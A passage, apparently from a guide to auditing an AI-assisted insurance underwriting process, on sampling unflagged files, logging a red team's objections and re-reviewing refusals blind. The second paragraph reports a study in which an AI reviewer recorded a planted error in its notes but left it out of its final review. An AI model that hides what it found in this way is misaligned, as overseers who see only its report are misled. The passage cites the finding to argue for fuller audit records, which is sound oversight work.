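The errors that both missed are the hardest to find, because nobody objected to them. Four errors in a sample of 100 unflagged files suggest about 34 among all 860, but the true number could be from about 14 to 85, so the record has to include the sample size. It should also list the evidence the auditors used, since the original files and the manual wouldn't reveal the riverside errors.

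The record should also include the red team's log of objections and replies, what happened after someone overruled an objection, and the reviewer's working notes. *ProReviewer* (2026) found cases in which an AI reviewer noted a planted error in its log but left it out of the final review. An outsider who saw only the final review would think the reviewer had missed the error, when it had found the error but not reported it.

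An insurer can't judge its decisions by claims alone. A house that doesn't flood this year may still have been a bad risk, and the insurer will never see claims from the people it turned away, so it would find some wrongful acceptances but no wrongful refusals. To find those, a second underwriter has to re-examine a sample of the refusals without seeing the first decision.

The insurer should also record when it changed the system, the critic or either one's instructions, since a catch rate measured before a change may no longer hold. The time spent on each objection is worth logging separately from the total. If an underwriter entered 40 rejections in 20 minutes, an auditor has good reason to doubt that she opened the files.
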